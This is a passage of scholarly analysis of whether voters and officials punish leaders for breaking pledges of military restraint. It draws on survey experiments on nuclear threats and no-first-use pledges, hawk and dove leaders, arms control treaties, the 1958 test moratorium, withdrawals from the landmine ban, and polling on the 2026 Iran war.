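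In the second comparison, which involved only presidents who had made the ambiguous threat, approval was significantly lower for the one who used nuclear weapons than for the one who did not. A president who cared about approval would therefore have had reason to hold back after making the threat, rather than being trapped into carrying it out. Neither kind of threat made respondents more likely to prefer nuclear use themselves.

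The result for ambiguous threats does not rule out a small drop in a president's ratings. About 160 people rated each president in the first comparison. An experiment of that size would probably detect a drop of a third of a standard deviation, roughly the amount by which Americans lowered their ratings of a leader for an empty threat in the seven-country replication. It would miss a drop half as large about two times in three.

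Respondents might have let the president off because they did not notice the nuclear hint. To check, the researchers asked 151 other people how likely various responses were after each threat. These participants rated nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the hint, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people understand the hint but do not treat it as binding. But with only about 75 people in each group, the follow-up would have detected only a large difference, so it gives this explanation modest support.

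A simpler explanation is that the president carried out the ambiguous threat. A heavy conventional attack can be overwhelming and devastating, and it was one of the military options the president had said were available. The public might have punished a president who did nothing, even after such a vague threat, but the experiment did not include that case.

Respondents' disapproval of the explicit threat also has two possible explanations. They may have objected to the inconsistency, or they may have objected to the president threatening nuclear war at all, which would be the belligerence cost that Kertzer and Brutger identified.

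The experiment tested only threats, but it suggests how the wording of a restraint pledge might matter. British Pugwash (2023) summarises British policy as considering nuclear use "only in extreme circumstances of self-defence". A prime minister who ordered a strike could always say that the circumstances were extreme, so voters might see no broken promise to punish. A promise never to use nuclear weapons first gives a leader no such excuse. Levy and colleagues suspected that vague promises to stay out of a war also make it easier for leaders to avoid punishment.

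If so, governments face a trade-off. Leaders can abandon a vague pledge with little harm to themselves, so a rival has little reason to believe it. An explicit pledge is easier to believe because breaking it could hurt the leader, but a cautious leader may refuse to make it for the same reason.

The analogy is limited because the explicit threat in the experiment committed the president to an action that many respondents opposed. They could punish the president for not carrying out the threat and still be glad that no nuclear strike took place. Voters would judge a broken no-first-use pledge after a strike had happened, and those who think the strike saved American lives may forgive even a very clear breach.

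### No-first-use pledges

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. India has a similar policy, but in 2003 it reserved the right to answer a major biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made a no-first-use pledge in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. The United States, Britain and France have never made such a pledge.

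Some polls suggest that voters would welcome such a promise. British Pugwash, part of an international network of scientists that works for disarmament, found public support for a no-first-use policy in its *2023 UK Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Weapons* (2023). It argues that the government should take more account of this support. In the same survey, 40 percent of British adults supported their country's possession of nuclear weapons, and many of them also favoured limits on those weapons.

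Support for a pledge in peacetime is weak evidence that voters would insist on it in a crisis. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) contrasts two earlier surveys of Americans. In one, 65 percent wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through an international treaty. In the other, the Iran study, nearly 60 percent would have backed a strike that killed 2 million people.

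Sukin and colleagues surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and found broad support for both nuclear deterrence and disarmament. They argue that the two views need not conflict, since people may see each as a way to reduce nuclear danger. Someone could want every country to give up first use, or nuclear weapons altogether, and still want their own government to strike if the alternative were the deaths of 20,000 of its soldiers. A leader deciding whether to break a no-first-use pledge has to worry about that second preference, which a poll about adopting the pledge doesn't measure.

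No published experiment appears to have measured how voters judge a leader who breaks a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so the penalty for doing so is unknown. The experiments on terrorists and Iran measure approval of a president who uses nuclear weapons first without having promised not to, which is one of the four outcomes needed to work out that penalty.

As a rough guide, suppose that breaking the pledge lowered the leader's approval by 12 points, as breaking a promise to stay out of a war did in the 2014 experiment. In the terrorist scenario, approval of a nuclear strike would fall from 48 to 36 percent when a conventional strike was equally likely to succeed, and from 77 to 65 percent when it was only half as likely. A leader who kept the pledge would be more popular only if the conventional strike won more approval than that. This seems likely in the first case, since about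 four in five people preferred the conventional strike, but doubtful in the second, where fewer than a third preferred it and it would fail more often than it succeeded.

The true penalty could be larger than 12 points. Voters could not overlook a nuclear explosion or dismiss it as a minor departure from policy, as they might if a government quietly exceeded a promised limit on its arsenal. A pledge might also change what people want, as the Paris climate pledge did, by giving those who already disliked nuclear weapons another argument against using them. But the penalty could also be smaller, because voters in a nuclear war would have much more to think about than whether their leader had kept a promise.

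A leader can also withdraw the pledge before using nuclear weapons. Russia dropped the Soviet pledge in peacetime, so voters had a change of doctrine to judge, not a broken promise. A government that expects a war could do the same in the weeks before it. An experiment on no-first-use pledges would need to include this case, since voters may forgive a leader who openly cancels a promise much more readily than one who breaks it without warning.

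A leader could write some of this flexibility into the pledge by including an exception like India's. If President Smith had done so, the attack on Okinawa might have released the United States from its promise. Voters would then have had no broken promise to object to, though the experiment suggests that many would still have objected to the nuclear strike. A rival would also know in advance which actions would end the promise, which it could not know if the leader only reserved the right to reconsider.

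### Whether officials follow public opinion

Public opinion can restrain nuclear use only if decision-makers pay attention to it. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on members of the British Parliament and government employees in Britain and the United States. Each participant considered three crises, and the researchers varied how strongly the public supported a nuclear strike.

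Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* includes a scenario in which Iran has carried out a chemical attack, so a nuclear response would be a first use. It reports that participants were significantly more willing to endorse the nuclear strike, and more likely to believe that their country would carry it out, when they read that the public favoured it.

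In another crisis, in which North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public support influenced British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on American government employees or members of Parliament. Smetana and colleagues suggest that other considerations become more important once someone has broken the nuclear taboo. Officials may think that a nuclear attack requires a particular response whatever voters say, or may assume that voters will want retaliation. Either way, public opinion seems to matter most for the decision a no-first-use pledge covers, which is whether to use nuclear weapons first.

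A public that opposes first use can give officials a reason to keep the pledge, while one that favours it can make them more willing to strike. The results concern what the public wanted, and nobody in the experiment had made a promise. Officials might respond less to anger about a broken pledge than to those preferences, especially if they expected the anger to fade while support for the strike lasted.

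American military officers and strategists are significantly more reluctant than the American public to support nuclear use, and members of the public who know or care more about nuclear weapons hold views closer to theirs. In a severe crisis, a leader may therefore face advisers who urge restraint and voters who want a strike. A no-first-use pledge could help such a leader by reducing how much popularity they would gain from a strike.

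In the third crisis, between India and Pakistan, the participants were only observers. They considered India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public strongly supported them. Officials seem to consider public opinion in another country when they judge what its government will do. If they judge promises the same way, a rival would believe an American no-first-use pledge less after reading that 60 percent of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The rival might find it more reassuring that 76 percent would choose a less reliable non-nuclear strike over a nuclear one, particularly since the targets in that experiment were China and Russia.

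## Leaders who hold back toward a rival

In most of the experiments on war and nuclear weapons, the leader had no history of favouring either force or diplomacy, but real voters usually know something about a leader's record. Richard Nixon was a fervent anti-communist before he opened relations with China in 1972, and the policy was a great success at home. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that a hawk loses less political support by making peace with a rival than a dove does. If this is true, how much support a leader loses by keeping a promise of restraint depends partly on who the leader is.

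### Why peace is riskier for a dove

In *The Politics of Risking Peace*, Schultz (2005) models two distrustful states that interact over two periods. At first, neither knows whether the other wants mutual cooperation. One state has two parties, one of which is more hawkish on average. In the first period, the government in office and the rival state each decide whether to cooperate. Voters see the outcome and then elect the government that will deal with the rival in the second period.

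If the government cooperates and the rival takes advantage, voters have good reason to distrust the rival. They want a government that will stop cooperating, and the hawkish party is the safer choice. A dove who made the overture is likely to lose office, while a hawk who made the same mistake already belongs to the party that voters now prefer. This can happen even if voters are not angry with the dove, because they only have to prefer a hawk for the next decision.

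A leader from a hawkish party also has more to gain from making the overture, because it moves them towards the political centre, where many voters are. The same overture from a dove may confirm a suspicion that the dove would cooperate with anyone. Schultz concludes that when trust is low but continued conflict is costly, the leader most likely to begin cooperation is a moderate from the more hawkish party. In the model, doves are better at getting a rival to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it. One likely reason is that a dovish successor has little reason to abandon a hawk's policy, while a dove's policy may be abandoned by a hawkish successor.

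A second explanation is that leaders know more about the rival than voters do. Voters can't check whether the rival is trustworthy, so they judge by who proposes to trust it. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, describes this as the standard account.

In an invented example, voters initially think there is an even chance that the rival is trustworthy. A hawk would make an overture to a trustworthy rival 60 percent of the time and to an untrustworthy one 5 percent of the time. For a dove, the figures are 95 and 60 percent. Voters should think the rival is 92 percent likely to be trustworthy after an overture from the hawk (0.60 divided by 0.65), but only 61 percent likely after one from the dove (0.95 divided by 1.55). Voters therefore learn much less from the dove's overture, even if both leaders read the same intelligence.

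### A friendly gesture to China

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) reports a series of survey experiments that tested whether voters treat hawkish and dovish leaders differently. One of them, described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Respondents read about a President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a possible flashpoint. The researchers randomly varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Democrat or a Republican.

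Half the respondents then read that the president had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, while the other half read that he had kept to the existing policy. The gesture raised disapproval by 35 points when the president was a dove and by 12 points when he was a hawk.

If the four groups were equal in size, the hawk's 23-point advantage over the dove has a margin of error of about 11 points. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Party does not explain it either, since hawks and doves were equally likely to be Republicans.

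Respondents then learned how China had reacted, and rated the president again. When China took advantage of the United States, respondents punished both the hawk and the dove, but the dove significantly more. When China responded with friendship, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but respondents still punished the dove.

A dove who cared only about approval would therefore not have made the gesture, even if certain that China would return it. A hawk might have, if a friendly reply was likely enough. Only about 150 people would have rated each president after each reply, so a gain of less than about 10 points for the hawk would be hard to distinguish from chance.

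Answers to the follow-up questions supported both explanations for the hawk's advantage. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

Voters may also judge a leader's character by the leader's policies. In *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, Friedman (2022) analysed American election surveys and found that hawkish positions help candidates even after accounting for how closely those positions match the voter's own. Voters associate hawkishness with strong leadership, though not with qualities such as decency or compassion. A preregistered experiment confirmed that hawkish positions make a leader seem stronger. So voters may agree with a leader's restraint and still think less of the leader for it, and a poll showing majority support for a restrained policy can understate how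 much the policy hurts the leader politically.

The historical record probably also understates how much support dovish leaders lose by pursuing diplomacy with rivals. According to Goldfien, earlier research suggests that they tend to do so when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If so, the doves who made peace were often those who could best withstand losing some support.

### Making a gesture and keeping a promise

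President Richards, the leader in Mattes and Weeks's experiment, had made no promise to China. The experiment measured how starting to hold back affects a leader's approval, whereas a leader who has pledged restraint has to decide whether to continue it. The results still help to estimate how much less popular restraint is than the alternative, which is one part of the difference in approval between keeping a promise and breaking it.

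Suppose Richards had promised to keep troops out of the Arctic, so that leaving them there would have broken the promise. Suppose also that he would have lost 12 points for breaking it, the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out of a war in the 2014 experiment. If approval fell by as much as disapproval rose, the hawk would be about equally popular whether he kept or broke the promise (12 − 12 = 0), while the dove would be about 23 points less popular if he kept it (12 − 35 = −23).

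This estimate may be too pessimistic about pledges not to build or deploy something new. Richards gave up a position the United States already held, and voters may object more to withdrawing than to not expanding. But the scenario did not include a recent hostile move by China, which would probably have made restraint less popular.

The calculation also assumes that voters penalise hawks and doves equally for breaking a promise, which no experiment described here has tested. The reasoning behind the hawk's advantage suggests that they may penalise doves less. Voters may infer that the danger is serious when a dove abandons a promise of peace, but suspect that a hawk who does so wanted to all along. A dove would then lose more than a hawk by keeping the promise and less by breaking it. Voters would do little to hold a dove to a pledge of restraint, and a rival would have to rely on the dove's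 own wish to keep it.

The second round of ratings comes closer to the situation of a leader with a promise to keep, because China had by then taken advantage of American restraint. But the scenario ended there, so the ratings do not compare a president who then kept the troops away with one who sent them back. Schultz's model includes a later decision about whether to continue cooperating, but its leader has not promised to do so.

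### What presidents pay for arms control

A treaty falls between a gesture and an existing promise, because it creates a new promise. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that American doves can get arms control treaties approved but have to concede more than hawks do, usually by agreeing to more military spending on things the treaty doesn't cover.

In their model, politicians weigh military strength against everything else the country could buy. If the country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and its rival spends *r*, a politician's payoff is

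(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what remains for other purposes, and the second is the country's share of what the two states are competing for. More hawkish politicians have a higher *g*.

An example with invented numbers shows why the Senate distrusts a dove. Both countries spend 10 percent, and a proposed treaty would cut both to 5. For a moderate with a *g* of 0.4, the payoff is 1.10 without the treaty, 1.15 if both sides comply, and 1.08 if the rival cheats, so the moderate signs only when expecting the rival to comply. For a dove with a *g* of 0.225, the payoff is about 1.01 without the treaty and 1.03 even if the rival cheats. The dove would sign in either case, so the Senate cannot tell from the signature whether the treaty is safe.

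An American treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will comply, so they look to colleagues who specialise in defence. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than other senators, and they can demand concessions in return for an endorsement. The endorsement remains informative even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because a specialist would demand larger ones to endorse an unsafe treaty.

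Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. In 1972, the Senate approved both of Nixon's arms control agreements with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2. Nixon had promised military leaders a new submarine and bomber, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, later wrote that the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway.

To get the 1979 SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union through the Senate, Jimmy Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator with a strong reputation on defence. Carter had proposed a 3 percent real increase in the defence budget, but Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 percent. On 12 December, Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty. Kreps and colleagues think he had come close to winning approval, although Nunn was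 still not fully satisfied after the announcement.

The later pair of treaties had more similar terms. George W. Bush's treaty with Russia passed with no votes against it in 2003. Barack Obama's replacement for it passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, after he had committed $85 billion over ten years to modernising nuclear weapons. Only 32 percent of the Republicans who voted supported Obama's treaty.

Two pairs of treaties cannot isolate the effect of a president's reputation. Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia had given some senators new reasons for doubt, and Republicans had a partisan interest in denying Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate partisanship from hawkishness in these cases. The China experiment supports their reading because it varied the president's party and reputation independently.

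The model leaves out voters, which is partly justified. Just before the vote on Obama's treaty, most Americans supported it, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. When the public pays so little attention, a president mainly has to satisfy senators and military leaders, and can do so by funding weapons programmes rather than abandoning the treaty. A leader might keep an unpopular pledge of restraint in the same way, by holding back on one weapon while spending more on others. The rival would then get exactly what was pledged but might be no safer. Neither the Soviet government nor the Russian one seems to have objected to the extra spending that Carter and Obama offered.

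Kreps and colleagues also suggest that a dove's reputation survives these deals because voters notice the treaty more than the spending that secured it. A dovish president can therefore arm heavily in other areas and still look soft.

### How the rival sees hawks and doves

A leader's restraint is more useful if it persuades the rival to hold back too. A reputation for hawkishness can make this harder, because the rival may suspect that a hawk's friendly gesture is a trap. Two experiments in April and May 2021 tested this by asking 2,389 and 2,186 Americans to respond to restraint by a foreign leader.

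The scenario was again a dispute in the Arctic in 2027, but this time a Russian leader closed some of his country's military bases there. In one experiment, the United States began with nine bases and Russia with seven, and in the other the numbers were reversed. The researchers varied whether the Russian leader was a hawk or a dove and how many bases he closed, then asked whether the American president should close bases in return.

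| Stronger side in the Arctic at first | Russian bases closed | Support for closing American bases | Extra support when the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | +16 |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | +12 |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | +3 (not significant) |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | +6 |

When a Russian leader closed one base, Americans were 31 points more likely to believe the leader wanted peace if that leader was a dove rather than a hawk. This was true in both experiments. But when Russia would still be stronger after closing the base, believing the leader was sincere did little to make people want to close American bases. Larger gestures did not significantly narrow the gap between dove and hawk leaders.

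The military balance mattered more than the leader's reputation. In the experiment where Russia began with more bases, support for closing American bases was 26 points higher when Russia closed seven bases, leaving the United States ahead, than when it closed one. Many people seem willing to answer restraint with restraint only if their country does not end up weaker than its rival. Even in the most favourable version, where a dovish leader closed five of seven bases, only about half of respondents wanted the president to do the same.

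These answers are about policy, not approval of a leader, but they suggest that few people would support a leader who holds back while the rival remains ahead, however sincere the rival seems.

Weakness at home may give a dove an additional advantage abroad. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a rival will concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because if the dove returns with nothing, voters may choose someone harder to deal with. On this view, the threat of punishment at home can help a dove obtain restraint from the rival. The 2021 experiments did not support a different explanation, that people favour doves because they hope to exploit them.

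Goldfien argues that whether a hawk or a dove makes the better peacemaker depends on the political system. Elected leaders have to convince voters who know less than they do, so a hawk's credibility is valuable. Dictators answer either to nobody or to officials, who are usually well informed about foreign affairs and don't need a hawk to tell them that a rival is trustworthy. A dovish dictator can therefore act on a sincere wish for peace.

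The US-Soviet and Egyptian-Israeli reconciliations fit this argument. Ronald Reagan and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin were elected hawks whose reputations helped them win support at home. Mikhail Gorbachev and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat were doves who did not have to win competitive elections and could take bold steps. Goldfien finds that their dovishness made them attractive partners for Reagan and Begin, and that Gorbachev and Sadat valued partners who could persuade their own publics. But both cases ended in peace and involved the same combination of leaders, so they cannot show how often that combination fails or how other combinations would have done.

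The argument also affects how far the 2021 experiments apply to American promises. The scenario described Russia as a non-democracy, and Goldfien expects foreigners to prefer doves as leaders of non-democracies. A foreign government considering an American promise might prefer a hawk, who would find it easier to defend the promise at home. A foreign public might still trust the dove more, but neither experiment included participants from outside the United States.

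### Restraint in return for restraint

In the China experiment, the American president moved first and risked getting no response from China. A later study of the US-China trade war surveyed both publics about both the first move and the response. In parallel experiments, one country cut its tariffs on the other, which then made an equal, smaller or larger cut, or none. The researchers varied which country moved first.

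The American and Chinese publics both wanted their government to respond to a tariff cut with one of its own. Approval of the three kinds of response ranged from 67 to 72 percent in the United States and from 77 to 84 percent in China. Americans somewhat preferred an equal cut, while Chinese respondents supported all three about equally.

People were less forgiving when their own country had made the first cut. In both countries, leaders' approval at home fell sharply if the rival responded with a smaller cut. A leader who shows restraint first can therefore lose support because of how the rival responds, even if the rival also makes a cut.

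Americans approved less, however, when their own government failed to return a Chinese tariff cut, which left the United States $100 billion better off relative to China, than when China failed to return an American cut, which left it $100 billion worse off. Voters who cared only about national advantage would have preferred the first outcome. This result is encouraging for promises that depend on the other side's conduct, because a government that accepts a rival's restraint and then refuses to hold back itself may lose support at home even though it has come out ahead.

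Military restraint is a harder test of public support than tariff cuts, which carry no military risk and can make goods cheaper for consumers at home. Americans were much less willing to close Arctic bases than to cut tariffs, though the questions differed too much for an exact comparison.

The trade study also comes closer than the other experiments to testing a kept promise, because a government that returns a concession is doing its part in an exchange the other side began. But neither government had promised in advance to respond.

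## Broken and kept restraint commitments since 1958

Respondents in a survey experiment learn of a promise and its breach within a minute or two, but real voters may have forgotten the promise by the time a leader breaks it, and politicians will argue over what it meant. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the recent withdrawals from the landmine ban and the American war on Iran give some idea of how much of the penalty found in experiments leaders also face in practice.

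### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Public fear of fallout grew as the tests multiplied. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too, and from that November neither country tested for almost three years.

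The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty requiring them to. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. His successor, John F. Kennedy, could therefore have resumed tests in 1961 without breaking the American promise, as long as he announced them beforehand.

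In July 1961, a Gallup poll found that Americans with an opinion favoured resuming nuclear tests by about two to one, although nobody had shown that the Soviet Union was cheating. Kennedy held back anyway, and his overall approval stayed above 70 percent throughout the year. Experiments measure approval of a leader's handling of one situation, so nothing else can offset an unpopular decision. A president's overall rating also reflects the economy, his manner and everything else he has done, so a popular president can keep an unpopular pledge with little visible loss of approval.

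The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. Kennedy answered two weeks later with a small underground explosion in Nevada, saying that the Soviet tests had left him no choice and stressing that his own had produced no fallout. He waited much longer to resume tests in the atmosphere. In March 1962 he announced that they would begin again in late April unless the Soviet Union accepted a treaty. It did not, and the tests went ahead.

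By then he faced little organised resistance. The National Security Council had agreed unanimously that the tests were necessary, according to JFK+50's *JFK RESUMES NUCLEAR TESTING IN THE ATMOSPHERE* (2018), a blog post that retells a contemporary *Newsweek* report. Former presidents Truman, a Democrat, and Hoover, a Republican, endorsed the decision within a day, and Truman added that the country should never have stopped testing. Scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of the harm to unborn children, but neither major party represented voters who agreed with them.

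Waiting for the Soviet Union to resume testing first also helped the United States abroad. American intelligence analysts had considered what would happen if the United States resumed first, and warned in the *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the Office of the Historian, that world opinion tended to recoil from nuclear weapons. Two days after the American atmospheric tests began, Battle, a State Department official, told the White House in *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* that allied countries supported the tests and that India, Egypt and Indonesia had reacted with more restraint than expected. He gave several reasons, including that Moscow had broken the moratorium first and that Kennedy had acted reluctantly.

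The public already favoured testing in the July poll, before any Soviet test, which doesn't fit the idea that Americans saw the moratorium as a bargain and abandoned it when the other side did. Suspicion that the Soviets would break it may have been enough to turn Americans against it. When pollsters later asked about a permanent test ban, 17 percent opposed one, and nearly all of them said that Russia would break it.

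By 1986 majority opinion had reversed. The Soviet Union stopped testing unilaterally in August 1985, and *Most Back Atom Test Ban* in the Los Angeles Times reported that 56 percent of Americans in an April 1986 Gallup poll wanted their country to join the moratorium, while 35 percent did not. Support was lower among respondents who thought a loss of nuclear strength posed a greater risk of war than the arms race did. The question stated that the Soviet Union was not testing, whereas respondents in 1961 had to take Soviet restraint on trust. President Reagan kept testing but had not promised to stop, so the poll measured a policy preference, not a reaction to a broken pledge.

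Many voters were also not paying attention, and people who do not know of a commitment cannot punish a leader for breaking it or reward one for keeping it. In 1963, Kennedy signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In a survey cited in *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970), about 13 percent of people opposed the treaty, but 22 percent of men and 47 percent of women had no opinion or had not heard of it.

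### Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, outlaws the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines. In 2025 five members bordering Russia or its ally Belarus decided to leave, and their parliaments approved the withdrawals by wide margins. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many exits.

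| Country | Vote in parliament | For | Against | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | April 2025 | 66 | 14 | December 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 2025 | 107 | 0 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | June 2025 | 81 | 1 | December 2025 |
| Finland | June 2025 | 157 | 18 | January 2026 |
| Poland | June 2025 | 413 | 15 | February 2026 |

Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reported that all five governments cited the growing military danger from Russia. Finland also said it still supported the treaty's humanitarian aims. In *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs attributed the decision to defence needs in a worse security environment.

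Russia had never joined the treaty, so it had broken no promise about mines. But its general conduct had changed, above all with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A government that promises restraint in return for a rival's restraint knows which act would release it from the promise. The five countries, however, had made their promise regardless of what Russia did with mines, and they gave it up because they had come to fear Russia more. Voters seem to accept that kind of reason, or at least politicians expected them to.

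Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that leaving the mine ban treaty would endanger civilians and weaken humanitarian law without making anyone safer. SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish peace and security research organisation, thought mines would add little to Finland's defences and complained that the government had settled the matter before a proper democratic debate. If that complaint is right, the absence of a public backlash is weaker evidence of what voters would have thought after hearing both sides.

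The votes are better evidence of what politicians expected than of what the public believed. In Poland, both the governing coalition and the main opposition party backed withdrawal, so neither could use the broken commitment against the other. A Pole who resented the withdrawal would have had to abandon both large parties to act on it, whereas Levy and colleagues' respondents could simply give a president a lower rating.

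Finland's parliamentary election in 2027 may provide a better test. The University of Helsinki's *Finns expect decision-makers to clear tensions in the international system* describes a spring 2026 survey that found growing tension over defence between supporters of two right-wing parties and those of the Left Alliance, though Finns still agree more on the subject than people in many countries. Even in Finland, voters who dislike the return of mines may be objecting to the mines themselves rather than to the abandonment of a signed commitment.

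The five also followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, giving six months' notice, and none laid mines while still bound. Voters were judging a cancelled promise rather than a broken one, as the Russian public was when its government dropped the Soviet no-first-use pledge. The treaty's rules encourage early withdrawal, because a country at war when the six months run out remains bound until the fighting ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave in peacetime, when the public can see the danger but not yet the mines or the injuries they cause.

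Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its Labour government won re-election in September 2025 after a campaign mainly about taxes and living costs. Keeping the promise evidently did not prevent its re-election, but the issue hardly featured in the campaign, so the result is little evidence of how Norwegians would have voted if it had.

### What Trump promised about war

Donald Trump made his clearest promise of restraint in his victory speech of 6 November 2024: "I'm not going to start a war. I'm going to stop wars" (*Remarks Accepting Election as the 47th President of the United States*). At a rally in Wisconsin the month before, he quoted the Hungarian prime minister's prediction that there would be no wars if Trump returned to office, then repeated it as his own, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. In his inaugural address, he said that American power would stop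 all wars (Gigafact, *Did Trump advocate against war during his 2024 presidential campaign?*, 2026).

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. In a television interview that June, Trump denied having guaranteed that there would be no war. Dale's *Fact check* found that Trump had made that promise repeatedly.

Trump had also campaigned on preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which gave the White House a better defence than denial. A spokesman quoted in *Do Trump's Iran Strikes Poll Well?* (Caldwell, 2026) presented the war as keeping that promise. Leaders who have made two promises that may conflict can usually claim to be keeping one of them.

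Trump made these promises to American voters, not to Iran, which makes them similar to the pledge in the 2014 experiment on backing in. If voters punish any broken restraint pledges, they should punish these, since the promises were about American soldiers and helped win their votes.

### Approval before and after the attack

Trump's supporters became more favourable to military action once he had taken it. POLITICO ran one poll in mid-January, when an attack was still hypothetical (reposted by Viral Trends Report, 2026), and another in March, after the war had begun (reported by Caldwell).

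| Support for military action in Iran | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters who call themselves MAGA Republicans | 61% | 81% |
| Other Trump voters | 42% | 61% |

The 20-point rises are only approximate, because one question concerned a possible attack and the other an attack under way. The Daily Beast mentioned another pre-war poll in which 53 percent of Trump voters opposed American involvement in Iran. Even so, many people who had not wanted the war came to support it after their own president broke his word to start it. Guisinger expected something similar on trade, where voters' views now follow their party.

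The rest of the public did not move with them. By late April, 61 percent of Americans called the use of force a mistake, while 79 percent of Republicans called it the right decision, according to a Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos survey reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poll* (2026). In May, the Institute for Global Affairs' *War President* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of the war and 19 percent disapproved. In July, only 61 percent of Republicans thought the war had been worth fighting, compared with 10 percent of Democrats, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026).

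*War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher 2026) reviews the polls from the first two months of the war. Presidents often gain support when a war begins, and George H. W. Bush gained 30 points from the Gulf War of 1991, but Trump gained none. His average approval was 41 percent just before the attack and 39 percent on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. It then stayed flat until late July, when renewed strikes killed several Americans, and by mid-August it was five points below its pre-war level.

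Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Trump's approval slipped from about 44 to 41 percent in roughly the five months before the war. At that rate it would have fallen about three more points by mid-August, leaving about two points of the fall to be explained by the war, the broken promise and all other new grievances combined. This estimate is crude because it treats rounded averages as exact and assumes a steady decline. It also doesn't count the missing rally, which may be further political damage from the war.

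The timing of the fall in Trump's approval is more informative. Voters knew on the first day that he had started a war, so anger at the broken promise should have appeared at once, while anger at the costs should have grown as petrol prices and casualties rose. His approval fell by two points in the first five weeks and by more after the deaths in July, which suggests that voters were reacting more to the costs than to the broken promise. However, the people who minded the broken promise most may have been Democrats who already disapproved of Trump, so their anger could not have lowered his approval.

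### The promise or the war

Several pollsters asked about the promise. The March POLITICO poll included a question on whether Trump had broken his pledge not to start new wars, and respondents could answer that he had broken it for good reason.

| | All respondents | MAGA Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the pledge unnecessarily | 37% | 19% |
| Broke it, but circumstances made this necessary | 25% | 36% |
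| Did not break it | 19% | 37% |
| Supported the strikes | 43% | 81% |

Even among Trump's firmest supporters, 55 percent agreed that he had broken his word, yet four in five of them backed the strikes.

Answers about the pledge also closely matched opinion of the war. Among all respondents, 44 percent excused the breach or denied it, and 43 percent supported the strikes. Among MAGA Republicans, 19 percent called the breach unnecessary, and 19 percent did not support the strikes. These totals cannot show whether the same people gave both answers. If most did, few supporters of the war condemned Trump for breaking the pledge, and people probably judged the broken promise by their opinion of the war.

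The wording made it easy for a supporter to admit the breach. The Post-ABC-Ipsos survey, which offered no such excuse, asked whether Trump's actions were consistent with his campaign positions. Only about 20 percent of Republicans said that they were not, while half said that they were. In the public as a whole, 46 percent saw an inconsistency, 22 percent did not and 30 percent were unsure. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Vast Majority Of Republicans Think Trump Broke Promise To End Foreign Wars* (2026) reports a poll from the war's first days in which 85 percent of Republicans and 73 percent of Democrats said that he had abandoned his pledge to end foreign wars. The Republican figure is so far from those in the other polls that it deserves little weight.

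Some voters did resent the broken promise. Fortune (2026) quotes a 28-year-old Texan who had voted for Trump and was frustrated that Trump had not kept the country out of foreign wars. He also opposed the war itself and thought its aim was impossible. Wilson's opponents had the same two grievances in 1917. An interview cannot show what the man would have thought of the war if Trump had never promised to avoid it.

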